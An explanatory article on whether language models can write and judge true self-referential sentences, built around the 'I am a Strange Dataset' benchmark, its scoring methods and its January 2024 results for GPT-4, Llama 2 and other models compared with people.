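# Can language models write true statements about themselves, and can they judge the ones they are given?

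## What does it mean for a language model to make or judge a statement about itself?

A self-referential statement makes a claim about itself, the text it appears in, or the speaker who produces it. "This sentence has five words" is a typical case. *I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a collection of self-referential test sentences, gives "This paper has six sections" as an everyday example.

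A large language model, the sort of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be asked to write a true self-referential statement or to judge whether one it is given is true. For a person these take nearly the same skill, since anyone who can count the words in a finished sentence can, with some trial and error, write a sentence that correctly states its own word count. The two tasks may require more distinct skills from a language model, partly because of how it produces text.

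### Tokens, probability and loss

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives a simplified example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. To write, the program picks one token, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next position. It never goes back to change an earlier token.

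The program usually draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At temperature 1, "all" keeps its probability of .44. At 0.5 its probability rises to .59, and at 0.1 to .95.

Loss, or surprisal, turns a probability into a measure of how unexpected a piece of text is. It is the negative logarithm of the probability:

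$$L = -\ln p$$

The loss for "all" is −ln(.44) ≈ 0.82, and for "that" it is −ln(.08) ≈ 2.53. A token that was certain would have a loss of 0. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their losses add. If "the" has a probability of .77 after "all", the two-word ending "all the" has a probability of about .34 and a loss of 0.82 + 0.26 = 1.08. Researchers can therefore score any ending, including those the model would hardly ever pick.

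A low loss means that the model gave the text a high probability, but probable text can be false. After "The capital of France is", a model assigns a higher probability to "Paris" than to "Tokyo". *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that this may be because the model has learned the fact, or only because "Paris" appears more often at the end of such statements. The difference rarely matters for capitals, but it matters a lot for a sentence about itself, because no text on the web contains the word count of a sentence that nobody has written before.

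### What a chain of thought adds

Many current models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate this reasoning token by token, just as they generate the answer, and the answer's tokens depend on it. Writing it out lets a model do longer computations, because a network can carry out only so many steps in sequence between one token and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts upper bounds on the longest computation that Google's Gemma 3 models can do without readable intermediate steps. Any longer computation has to pass through the written text.

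How much written reasoning helps depends on the task. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had small open models tidy a simulated file system in which a background process kept locking and unlocking files. The process reported which file it had touched but not whether that file was now locked, so the model had to work this out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one. With reasoning, between 1.4% and 2.3% did. Filler text of the same length did not produce this improvement. When Mouseli and Moayedi swapped in reasoning written for a slightly different history, the model followed it, so in this task the model's actions depended on the content of the written reasoning. They caution that a chain of thought may matter less in other tasks, because it can also describe a decision without causing it.

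One of their results, about written notes that go out of date, bears directly on self-reference. When a file was correctly noted as unlocked and a later event locked it, Qwen3-8B without fresh reasoning still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases. A word count written halfway through a sentence also goes out of date, because the next word makes it wrong.

A chain of thought also makes writing harder to separate from judging. The model can draft a sentence, count its words, and correct the sentence if the count is wrong, all before giving its answer. The writing test then also tests judging, so writing scores with and without reasoning measure different things.

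### The sentence, the answer and the model

The "self" in a self-referential statement can be the sentence itself. For example, "This sentence has five words" is true, and "This sentence has six words" is false. A reader only needs to count the words to check either one.

A model's statement about itself can also be about the answer it is in the middle of writing. Suppose a reply opens with "My reply will be under fifty words." Whether this is true depends on the length of the finished reply, which isn't settled when the model writes the sentence. The model can also make the statement true by stopping early, which puts it closer to a promise than to a report.

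In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about replies they were not going to write, so a model could not treat its answer as a promise and then write a reply to match. For example, they asked what the second character of the model's output would be if it had to continue the phrase "Early in 1931, the". A model that would continue with "Kingdom of Nejd" should answer "i".

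Finally, the "self" can be the model. "I am a transformer-based language model" is true of most chatbots (the transformer is the network design that most of them share). "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is true when GPT-4o writes it and false when Claude does. Nobody can check a statement like "I cannot tell how I chose that word" just by reading it. That would take some knowledge of what happened in the network when it picked the word, and of whether the model had access to any of that afterwards. A confident explanation can also be wrong. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that models can misdescribe the mechanisms they use to calculate, so "I carried the one" may be false even when the sum is right.

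Some statements fit more than one of these categories. Thrush and colleagues mention "This sentence was generated by me, HAL9000", which is about both the sentence and its speaker.

Separately, a statement may be metalinguistic, meaning that it is about language, such as words, letters, grammar, order or meaning. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives the example "The expression 'kick the bucket' is an idiom meaning 'die'", which is metalinguistic but not self-referential. "I am Douglas Hofstadter" refers to its speaker, so it is true if Hofstadter writes it and false if a chatbot does, but it makes no claim about language. "This sentence has five words" is both self-referential and metalinguistic. A model may fail on it because it is bad at counting words in general, or because it loses track of the fact that the words to count include the ones it is writing.

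### Testing whether a model can write a true one

A generation test measures the writing side. Researchers can run one in several ways, and the results don't mean the same thing.

The most controlled version of the test gives the model a beginning and two endings, one true and one false, and compares the losses on the endings. For example, "This sentence has" could be followed by "five words" or "six words". Suppose a model gives the true ending a probability of .02 and the false one .03 (invented numbers). The losses are 3.91 and 3.51, so the model fails the item because the false ending has the lower loss. Random guessing would score 50%. The case for this method is the one that *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) makes for grammar tests. The probability of a string reflects, by definition, how likely the model is to generate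 it, and comparing two strings that differ in only one respect isolates that respect.

The two endings in this example have a combined probability of 5%, so the model would nearly always have written something else. Passing the item would show only a preference between two endings that someone else wrote. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide.

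Alternatively, a tester can ask the model to write a self-referential sentence under a constraint, such as one that states its own word count and mentions a giraffe. A short program can check the result. The model has no options to guess between, and the constraint rules out stock examples it may have seen many times in training, such as "This sentence has five words." However, failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have failed because of the constraint rather than the self-reference. A matched task without self-reference, such as stating the word count of a sentence the tester supplies, helps distinguish the two.

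A model asked to write any true sentence that describes itself, with no other constraint, can write "This sentence is in English" every time. That claim is true however the sentence ends, so the model has nothing to work out. Success at this task therefore shows little about the model's ability, though a failure would be more informative.

### Testing whether a model can judge one

A verification test, which some papers call validation, measures how well a model judges the statements it is given. In the simplest form, the tester asks the model whether a statement is true or false. The model can write out its answer, which is the natural choice when it reasons first, or the tester can read the verdict from the probabilities the model assigns to the next word. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the second method with sentiment classification. They give the model "The sentiment of the sentence 'I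 like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. A tester can get a verdict on a self-referential sentence the same way, by comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False".

A bias towards answering "True" or "False" can distort a model's verdicts. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of .9 after a true sentence and .7 after its false counterpart, with the rest going to "False". Its verdict is "True" for both, which is wrong for the false sentence. A ranking test can still detect that the model distinguishes the two. It checks only whether the model gives "True" a higher probability after the true sentence than after the false one, so this model passes.

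Ranking two sentences is a more lenient test than judging one, but it is also more artificial. Someone who wants to know whether a sentence is true seldom has a counterpart to compare it with, so they need a judgment of that sentence alone. Ranking also assumes that one sentence in the pair is true and the other false, which doesn't hold for a sentence like "This sentence is false".

A ranking test of judging resembles the two-ending test of writing, since both compare a true statement with a false one. But the writing test measures the loss on the statement's last words, while the ranking test measures the loss on the word "True" after the whole statement and a question about it. These are predictions of different tokens in different contexts, so the two results need not agree.

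| What the statement is about | Writing one | Judging one | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence | State its own word count correctly | Say whether "This sentence has six words" is true | Counting the words |
| The answer being written | Announce a short reply, then keep it short | Say whether a promised length fits the reply that followed | The finished reply |
| The model | Say whether it is good at 3-digit multiplication | Say whether "You are bad at 3-digit multiplication" is true | Testing the model's behaviour |
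| The model's inner workings | Report how it chose a word | Say whether someone else's account of that choice is right | Measuring or altering the network's internal state |

The further down the table a statement is, the less its writer can change the thing it describes. Someone who writes a sentence about its own length can change the sentence until the claim fits, and someone who announces a short reply can cut the reply. But a model that describes its own multiplication cannot improve its multiplication by choosing different words. Writing and judging are more alike in the lower rows, because both require getting a fixed fact right. The source of the statement also matters more there.

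### Introspection and privileged self-access

A model can make true statements about itself without examining itself in any sense. In Lindsey's example, a model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to say so.

Introspection is learning about one's own states from the states themselves, rather than from general knowledge or from watching one's own behaviour. Lindsey requires that a model's description of its state be accurate, that it change if the state changes, and that the state influence the description inside the network rather than through text the model has already produced. He adds that the model must register the state as its own before reporting it, but does not claim to have shown this directly.

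Privileged self-access is a model's ability to identify facts about itself more reliably than another system with the same outside information could. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use hunger as an example. A person knows directly that they are hungry, while others must infer it from facial expressions, words or physiological measurements.

Researchers disagree about whether introspection requires privileged access. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition that doesn't require it. Under their definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example. An experimenter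 takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the reading, and he correctly says that he has a fever. His report is accurate and his temperature caused it, but he learned about the fever in a way that anyone in the room could have.

They support this with an experiment on sampling temperature. Four models wrote a sentence and then said whether their own temperature was high or low. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always said high, and when asked for a "factual" one, they said low, whatever the real setting was. They were also no better at judging their temperature than other models that saw only the request and the sentence. Song and colleagues therefore require that a model's process for learning about itself be more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without the limit on computation, no access would count as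 privileged, because an outsider with a full copy of the network could, with enough computation, reproduce whatever the model computes.

The stricter definition seems right for anyone who hopes to ask a model about itself instead of hiring an outside evaluator, because asking the model saves nothing if an outsider could have produced the same report as easily.

Judging "This sentence has five words" requires no privileged access, because any reader can see the words and a second model can count them as well as the first. Privileged access becomes an issue when the statement is about replies the model has not written yet or about the workings of its network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports mixed results so far in these cases.

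## How can the two abilities be measured on the same sentences?

Thrush and colleagues built *I am a Strange Dataset* to test both abilities on the same sentences. It consists of pairs of statements, one true and one false, and each pair can serve as both a generation test and a verification test.

### One beginning, two endings

Each example has a beginning and two possible endings with the same number of words. One ending makes the finished statement true and the other makes it false. The false ending would be correct if "this sentence" meant only the beginning.

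The unfinished sentence "The penultimate word in this sentence is ..." has seven words, and the second-to-last is "sentence". But adding "sentence" at the end makes "is" the second-to-last word, so the claim is false. The correct ending is "is", which gives the awkward but true sentence "The penultimate word in this sentence is is".

The same thing happens with word counts. "The number of words in this sentence is" has eight words, so "eight" describes the beginning correctly. But the word that completes the sentence brings the total to nine, so the true ending is "nine".

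A model that picks whichever ending fits the text so far will get every example wrong. This isn't true of ordinary pairs. For example, "This sentence has" could end in "five words" or "six words". The beginning has three words, so a model that left the ending out of its count would have no particular reason to prefer the false ending, "six words".

The examples aren't all English sentences. One is a short Python function that stores the text "theoretically, this function" and, in its last line, calls itself with either "recurses infinitely" or "stops eventually". The function would stop without that line, but each call leads to another, so "recurses infinitely" is the true ending.

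### The examples

Four annotators with several years of experience in computer science, linguistics or cognitive science wrote 208 examples by hand. Thrush and colleagues gave them the rules for the endings and encouraged them to be as creative as possible. Of the 208 examples, 200 form the test, three appear as samples in the prompts, and five are for training the human annotators. The test examples give 400 finished statements, half of them true.

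An expert annotator then labelled the examples with ten tags for the knowledge they require. Each example has about two tags on average. The most common is Negation & Scope (94 examples), which covers words such as "all" and "none". Location of Element (55) is about where something stands in a sentence, Sub-Word (48) is about letters, syllables and other parts of words, and Sensory (42) is about how a text looks, sounds or would taste. Grammaticality (25) requires knowledge of grammatical terms. One example says that its author used the active voice, then adds a passive clause, which makes "only active voice" false. The table shows examples of the other five tags and of Negation & Scope.

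| Beginning | True ending | False ending | Tag | Examples with this tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last word you will read before the period is | actually "dog". | not "dog". | Negation & Scope | 94 |
| The number of words in this sentence is | nine. | eight. | Numerical Operations | 62 |
| This sentence | has a verb. | lacks a verb. | Existence of Element | 31 |
| The penultimate word of this sentence is in the | Español language. | Inglés language. | Multi-Channel | 24 |
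| If you added a word here: _ this sentence would be | thirteen words. | eleven words. | Hypothetical | 24 |
| Is there an answer that follows this question? | Yes. | No. | Question | 22 |

The Multi-Channel example, which mixes languages, is the trickiest of these. Only "Español" makes the sentence true. "Inglés" (Spanish for "English") would correctly describe the beginning on its own, where the second-to-last word is the English word "in". But adding "Inglés language" makes "Inglés" the second-to-last word, and that word is Spanish.

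A model could handle self-reference and still fail this example because its Spanish is poor. So Thrush and colleagues also wrote control versions of some examples, in which the same claim is about a different sentence.

The rules don't limit how hard an example can be. One annotator wrote ten that a second expert could not understand without an explanation, and Thrush and colleagues released them separately as "I am an Impossible Dataset". One of the ten claims that the letter counts of its words give the first thirteen digits of π. Its beginning has twelve words, one short of thirteen, and its ending is either "Errorless" or "Erroneous". Both words have nine letters and the thirteenth digit is 9, so either word completes the series and "Errorless" is true.

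### Scoring a pair

There are four ways to score a pair, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. The example below shows how, using the word-count pair and an imaginary model with invented probabilities and answers.

Write $b$ for the beginning, $e_t$ for the true ending and $e_f$ for the false one. $L(x \mid y)$ is the model's loss on the text $x$ when it follows the text $y$. The generation score compares the losses on the two endings:

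$$g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L(e_t \mid b) < L(e_f \mid b) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model gets only the beginning of the sentence, with no instructions. Suppose it gives "nine" a probability of .04 and "eight" .06, so the losses are 3.22 and 2.81. The false ending, "eight", has the lower loss, so the model scores 0.

For verification, the tester compares the losses on "True" and "False" after a prompt that contains a finished statement. Let $p_t$ be the prompt with the true statement and $p_f$ the prompt with the false one. Each correct judgment earns half a point:

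$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{L(\text{True} \mid p_t) < L(\text{False} \mid p_t)\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{L(\text{True} \mid p_f) > L(\text{False} \mid p_f)\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Thrush and colleagues used two prompts for this score. The zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, and the few-shot prompt adds six statements from three pairs, with their correct answers.

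Suppose the imaginary model gives "True" a probability of .70 and "False" .30 after the sentence that ends in "nine". After the sentence that ends in "eight", it gives them .60 and .40. It judges both sentences true, but only one is, so it scores ½.

Relative verification is a ranking test that uses the same losses:

$$v_r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{L(\text{True} \mid p_t)}{L(\text{False} \mid p_t)} < \dfrac{L(\text{True} \mid p_f)}{L(\text{False} \mid p_f)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

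A lower ratio means the model leans more towards "True". For the true sentence the ratio is 0.357 / 1.204 ≈ 0.30, and for the false one it is 0.511 / 0.916 ≈ 0.56. The model leans towards "True" both times, but more strongly for the true sentence, so it scores 1.

This formula divides losses, not probabilities. If the probabilities of "True" and "False" add up to 1, dividing either one ranks the two statements the same way. The rankings can differ when the model gives a lot of probability to other words. Suppose "True" and "False" get .10 and .05 after a true statement, and .50 and .30 after a false one. "True" is twice as likely as "False" after the true statement and 1.67 times as likely after the false one, so the model seems to favour the true statement. But the loss ratios are 0.77 and 0.58, so the model scores 0.

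In the chain-of-thought version of the test, the model writes out its reasoning and a program searches the text for the words "true" and "false". If $G(p)$ is what the model writes after the prompt $p$, in lower case, the score is:

$$v_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{“true”} \in G(p_t),\ \text{“false”} \notin G(p_t)\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{“false”} \in G(p_f),\ \text{“true”} \notin G(p_f)\}$$

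Suppose the imaginary model counts nine words in the true sentence and concludes that "the statement is true". That earns half a point. For the false sentence it writes, "It is not true that there are eight words, so the statement is false." This answer is correct, but it earns nothing because it contains both "true" and "false". The model's total is half a point.

The same model has now scored 0, ½, 1 and ½ on the same two sentences.

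String matching can also give credit for wrong reasoning. One statement in the dataset says that the digit "1" appears in it "exactly 1 plus one times". The digit appears twice, so the statement is true. GPT-4 was marked correct for judging it true, although it explained that the digit appears once and the word "one" appears once. GPT-4 gave only seven answers that contained both "true" and "false" or neither, but many of the open models often gave no verdict. A model that never writes "true" or "false" scores 0% on this measure, so a score below 50% may mean only that the model did not answer in the expected form.

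The generation score requires the loss on every token of both endings. When Thrush and colleagues collected their results in January 2024, OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position, which was enough to compare "True" with "False" but not to score whole endings. Claude 2's interface gave no probabilities, so only the chain-of-thought score was possible. The study therefore measures only judging for GPT-4 and Claude 2, and can compare writing with judging only for open models.

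### The human comparison

Thrush and colleagues also had people judge the 400 statements. They hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and collected up to ten judgments per statement. They put the two statements from each pair in different batches. The workers' instructions were almost the same as the models' few-shot prompt and included the same six solved examples. The workers could search the web and use a translation tool, but not an AI assistant.

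The workers had no special training in linguistics, but they were screened. They had to be in the United States and have Amazon's "master" status, at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more. They also had to judge five practice statements correctly and confirm that they knew basic Python or could look it up.

To score people the same way as models, Thrush and colleagues used the share of workers who answered "True" or "False" in place of the model's losses. A statement therefore counts as correctly judged if most of its workers were right. The human scores of 89% (verification) and 93% (relative verification) are thus scores for groups, which can do much better than their members. If ten people are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right 92% of the time. Real workers probably share some mistakes, which would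 reduce this advantage, but a single worker may still have scored well below 89%.

Nobody asked the workers to write or complete a sentence, so there is no human score for generation. It's plausible that people also find these sentences harder to write than to judge. Thrush and colleagues describe such statements as very time-consuming to create and easy to verify.

### What can distort the scores

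A score of 50% on generation looks like guessing, but the design of the endings means that it can also hide some real ability. Suppose a model solves a share $c$ of the examples, picks the ending that fits the text so far in a share $s$, and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is

$$c + \frac{1 - c - s}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c - s}{2}$$

A model that always judges by the text so far scores 0%. A model that solves 40% of the examples and falls for the false ending in another 40% scores 50%, the same as a model that guesses every time. The average score depends only on the difference between $c$ and $s$, so a tester would need other examples, with false endings that don't fit the beginning, to tell these two models apart.

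The false endings probably also mislead models more in the generation test than in the verification test. When a model assigns a probability to an ending, it has only the beginning of the sentence, which the false ending fits. In the verification test it has the whole sentence, and would have to ignore the last few words to make the same mistake. Every example in the dataset has this form, but many self-referential statements, like "This sentence is in English", are true at every stage of writing. The dataset may therefore exaggerate how much harder it is to write true self-referential statements than to judge them.

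The instructions differ too. The verification prompts instruct the model to decide whether a self-referential statement is true. The generation test has no instruction to prefer true statements, and people write false self-referential sentences as jokes or puzzles. They may be more likely to write "This sentence lacks a verb" than "This sentence has a verb" because the first is false. A model that gives the false sentence the lower loss might still correctly judge it false in the verification test.

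Matching the endings by number of words doesn't make them equally easy to predict. "The penultimate word in this sentence is is" ends with the same word twice in a row, which is rare in English, so a model may give the true ending a high loss for that reason alone. Testers can correct for how common each ending is in general, but the generation score uses the raw losses.

Endings with the same number of words can also have different numbers of tokens. If one ending is a single token with a loss of 3 and the other is two tokens with a loss of 2 each, the single-token ending scores better when the tester adds up the losses and worse when the tester averages them. Examples about spelling or layout pose a further problem, because a model receives tokens rather than the individual letters a person sees. Thrush and colleagues suggest this may account for some of the failures, but they ran no tests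 to separate the effects of different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens.

Verification has its own weakness. A model can score 50% by answering "True" every time, since it gets half a point for each pair. The few-shot prompt may encourage this, because its six solved examples alternate between "True" and "False" and end on "False", so a model that continues the pattern will answer "True".

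The margin of error can help identify models that always give the same answer. A model that guessed separately on each of the 400 statements would score about 50%, with a margin of roughly 5 points either way, because some pairs would score 0 and others 1. A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly ½ on every pair, so its margin is zero. The base version of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, scored 50% on zero-shot verification with a margin of only 1.25 points, so it must have given the same answer to both statements in nearly every pair.

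A stricter rule would give one point only when the model judges both statements correctly. A model that always answers "True" would then score 0%, and a model that guesses would score 25%.

Some statements are also hard to call true or false. The dataset labels "Why doesn't this question have an answer? It does, though." as true. GPT-4 called it false and was marked wrong, but Thrush and colleagues concede that there is a case for its answer, because the question rests on a false assumption that the reply then corrects. The alternative ending, "It just doesn't", is more clearly false, since it is itself an answer. They therefore consider the generation and relative verification scores fairer on ambiguous examples, because both compare the two endings and a model only has to pick the one that makes the statement closer to the truth.

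With 200 pairs, the generation and relative verification scores have a margin of about 7 points either way, so small differences between models could be due to chance. Later models may also have seen the examples in training. Thrush and colleagues encrypted the released dataset to keep it out of text that companies collect from the web, and published the decryption script with it. The examples printed in the paper, including the one about the penultimate word, are not encrypted, so a fair test of a newer model should leave them out or use new sentences built to the same rules.

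## How well have models done at preferring true self-referential sentences and at judging them?

In January 2024, Thrush and colleagues tested fourteen models on their 200 pairs of self-referential sentences. The generation test could be run on eleven of them, and none was clearly better than chance at preferring the true ending. GPT-4 was the only model to beat chance on every verification measure, and people did far better. These models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published results from the same tests on newer ones.

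### Scores from January 2024

The table gives percentage scores, with 95% margins, for eight of the models and for the human workers. Guessing would score 50%. Mixtral is an open model from the French company Mistral. "7B" stands for seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. Unless marked "chat", the Llama and Mixtral rows are for base models, which have not been trained as chatbots.

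| Model | Generation | Verification, zero-shot | Verification, few-shot | Relative, zero-shot | Relative, few-shot | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 ± 7.0 | 50.0 ± 1.3 | 50.5 ± 2.4 | 48.5 ± 7.0 | 55.5 ± 7.0 | 5.3 ± 2.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.0 ± 7.0 | 51.5 ± 3.3 | 53.8 ± 3.5 | 50.5 ± 7.0 | 59.5 ± 6.8 | 4.5 ± 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.5 ± 7.0 | 58.5 ± 3.8 | 51.8 ± 2.1 | 57.0 ± 7.0 | 57.0 ± 7.0 | 3.5 ± 1.9 |
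| Llama 2 70B | 57.0 ± 7.0 | 53.3 ± 3.3 | 55.3 ± 2.9 | 60.0 ± 6.8 | 57.5 ± 6.8 | 2.5 ± 1.4 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 52.5 ± 7.0 | 54.3 ± 4.3 | 50.0 ± 2.0 | 56.0 ± 7.0 | 57.5 ± 6.8 | 23.5 ± 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 53.0 ± 3.0 | 53.0 ± 3.4 | 56.5 ± 7.0 | 61.0 ± 6.8 | 51.0 ± 4.6 |
| Claude 2 | – | – | – | – | – | 52.8 ± 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | – | 59.3 ± 4.3 | 60.3 ± 4.5 | 64.5 ± 6.5 | 66.0 ± 6.5 | 66.0 ± 4.8 |
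| People | – | – | 89.3 ± 3.4 | – | 93.0 ± 3.8 | – |

Llama 2 70B had the best generation score, 57% (114 of 200 pairs). The margin of error extends down to 50%, so guessing could have produced this score. Even if it didn't, the score could understate the model's ability, because a model that solves half of the examples, chooses the false ending consistently in 36%, and guesses on the rest would also score 57%.

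All eleven open models scored above 50% on generation, averaging 54%. Eleven fair coins would all land heads only about once in 2,048 tries, but the models' scores weren't independent, because the models were all tested on the same 200 pairs and probably trained on similar text. If the true endings happened to use slightly more common phrases than the false ones, all eleven scores would rise together.

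GPT-4, the best model of the time, has no generation score because OpenAI's interface did not return the probabilities that the test needs. Its scores of 59% to 66% are for judging only. Thrush and colleagues called generation the main ability they wanted to test, and apparently the hardest.

The open models scored so close to chance on both kinds of test that a difference between writing and judging would be hard to detect. Llama 2 70B, for example, scored 57.0% on generation and 57.5% and 60.0% on relative verification, the measure most similar to generation.

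Some open models beat chance on single measures of judging. Mixtral scored 58.5% on zero-shot verification, almost the same as GPT-4, but only 51.8% when the prompt included six solved examples. The small margin around the lower score implies that Mixtral gave both statements the same verdict in about nine pairs out of ten. Llama 2 70B chat did much the same and scored exactly 50% on few-shot verification. It still scored 57.5% on relative verification with the same prompt, so it may have had some ability to judge the statements even though it tended to repeat one answer.

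GPT-4 scored 66% when it wrote out its reasoning and 60% when it answered directly after the solved examples. The 66% includes the sentence about the digit "1", which GPT-4 judged correctly after miscounting. Thrush and colleagues didn't report how many other correct verdicts rested on bad reasoning, so GPT-4 may have correctly worked out fewer than 66% of the statements. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were indistinguishable from guessing even with reasoning. The open models scored very low in the last column mostly because they failed to give a clear verdict.

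People scored 29 and 27 points higher than GPT-4 on the two measures where both were tested. The human scores are for groups of up to ten workers, which inflates them, but probably not by enough to account for the whole gap.

### The same claims about another sentence

Thrush and colleagues wrote a control version of 95 examples, to separate trouble with self-reference from trouble with counting, spelling or grammar. In the control, "this sentence" becomes "the following sentence", and the original sentence is added below. In one case, the first line states that the sentence below has nine words, and the second line is the original, "The number of words in this sentence is nine." To judge the first line, the model still has to count to nine, but the words it counts are in a different sentence from the one it is judging.

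Most models did no better on the control, which had no self-reference, so self-reference can't have been the main obstacle for them. On generation, ten of the eleven open models scored slightly lower on the control than on the original examples and one scored the same, though the differences were all within the margins of error.

GPT-4 was the exception. It scored higher on the control in all five comparisons, but only the difference on zero-shot verification, 12.1 points (± 6.8), is clearly larger than its margin. The other differences were 3.7 points (± 6.8) on few-shot verification, 10.5 and 6.3 points (± 10.5 for both) on relative verification, and 1.1 points (± 7.4) with chain of thought.

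The study made 63 comparisons of this kind without chain of thought. About three should fall outside their margins by chance, and two did. These were GPT-4's 12.1-point difference and a small difference in the opposite direction for a Mistral model. But GPT-4's difference is about three and a half standard errors, and chance would produce one that large in only about 3% of studies with 63 comparisons, so it is probably real, at least for that prompt. It's less clear that it reflects a lasting difficulty with self-reference, because giving GPT-4 six solved examples reduced it by more than two thirds. GPT-4 may have partly misunderstood the task.

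GPT-4 also made plain mistakes on the control. In one statement, nearly every word appears twice ("Out out of of all all the the words words ..."), and the claim is that all of its words are repeated. This is false because the last two words, "are repeated", appear only once. GPT-4 called it true, and gave the same answer in the control version, where the claim was about the following sentence.

The control doesn't remove self-reference completely, because the original sentence is still there. That sentence is always true when the sentence above it is true, so a model can reach the correct verdict by judging either. The control text is also about as unusual as the original. Thrush and colleagues suspect that training data contains few sentences like these because they take so long to write. They add that people have almost surely read even fewer yet do much better, so rarity can't be the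 whole explanation.

In one of Thrush and colleagues' ten "impossible" examples, GPT-4 failed at the self-reference itself. The example begins with "Fivetune favors the bold", in which the "four" sound of "fortune" has become "five". The second sentence is about being "snined" after a meal, in which the "eight" sound of "sated" has become "nine". The third says that all the number sounds, including its own, have increased by two. This is true, because the actual increase is one, and "one" is itself a number sound that is raised to "two". GPT-4 recognised both "fortune" and "sated" but answered "false", because it took "two" literally instead of applying the rule to the sentence that states it. Thrush and colleagues wouldn't expect a typical person to understand this example either.

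### Which sentences were hardest

The table gives scores for the ten tags that describe what knowledge an example requires. The middle column averages over all models and all measures except chain of thought. The last column gives GPT-4's scores with chain of thought.

| Tag | All models, average | GPT-4, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 62.6 | 72.7 ± 10.2 |
| Existence of Element | 61.0 | 75.8 ± 12.1 |
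| Negation & Scope | 57.3 | 72.8 ± 6.5 |
| Grammaticality | 56.3 | 80.0 ± 11.0 |
| Sensory | 55.7 | 56.0 ± 9.5 |
| Multi-Channel | 55.2 | 60.4 ± 14.6 |
| Numerical Operations | 51.8 | 55.7 ± 9.3 |
| Sub-Word | 51.5 | 62.5 ± 9.4 |
| Hypothetical | 48.6 | 45.8 ± 12.5 |
| Location of Element | 47.7 | 71.3 ± 8.8 |

On average, the models did best at saying whether a sentence contains an answer or a verb, and were at chance when they had to count, deal with letters or find a word's position. But GPT-4 beat chance on Sub-Word examples by every measure, and its score on Location of Element rose from 58% with solved examples to 71% with chain of thought, perhaps because writing out the words helped it find the right one.

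GPT-4 scored between 53% and 56% on Numerical Operations by all five measures, so it was at chance on counting even when it could write out a count. Its overall score of 66% combines these results with a much higher score of 80% on grammar questions.

Generation scores look better than chance only when they are broken down by tag. Llama 2 13B preferred the true ending in 31 of the 42 Sensory examples, or 73.8% (± 13.1), and five other open models also beat chance on that tag. Across eleven models and ten tags, eleven of the 110 scores were above chance, compared with about three expected by luck. But these scores aren't independent, because a few easily predicted endings could have helped all the models at once. On zero-shot verification of the same Sensory examples, Llama 2 13B scored 45.2%.

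The opposite happened with an early version of Mistral 7B on the 22 Question examples. It preferred the true ending in only 8 of them, but in zero-shot relative verification it ranked the true statement above the false one in 19. I would distrust samples this small if they were the only sign of a difference between preferring true statements and judging them, and they come from a large set of results.

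 They are at least compatible with a model preferring one thing when it writes and another when it judges.

### Did larger models do better?

Larger open models scored slightly higher. The average over all measures except chain of thought was 52.9% for the 7B models, 53.3% for the 13B models, 54.7% for Mixtral 8x7B and 55.3% for the 70B models. If size made no difference, all 24 possible orders of these four averages would be equally likely, and only one of them rises consistently with size. Thrush and colleagues therefore give the trend a p-value of 1/24, or 0.042.

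That is the lowest value this test can give with four model sizes, and it depends on a difference of 0.3 points between the 7B and 13B models. Chat training made about as much difference as size. The base versions of Llama 2 13B, Mixtral and Llama 2 70B scored 1.7 to 2.6 points higher than their chat versions, while scores rose 2.4 points in total from 7B to 70B.

Thrush and colleagues took the trend as evidence that models may need more than 70 billion parameters to match people. But if every tenfold increase in size added another 2.4 points, a model a thousand times larger than Llama 2 70B would still score only about 63%, which is below the human score. If a later model scores much higher, the explanation would have to be something else, such as better training, written reasoning, or a trend that becomes steeper.

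### No re-test on newer models

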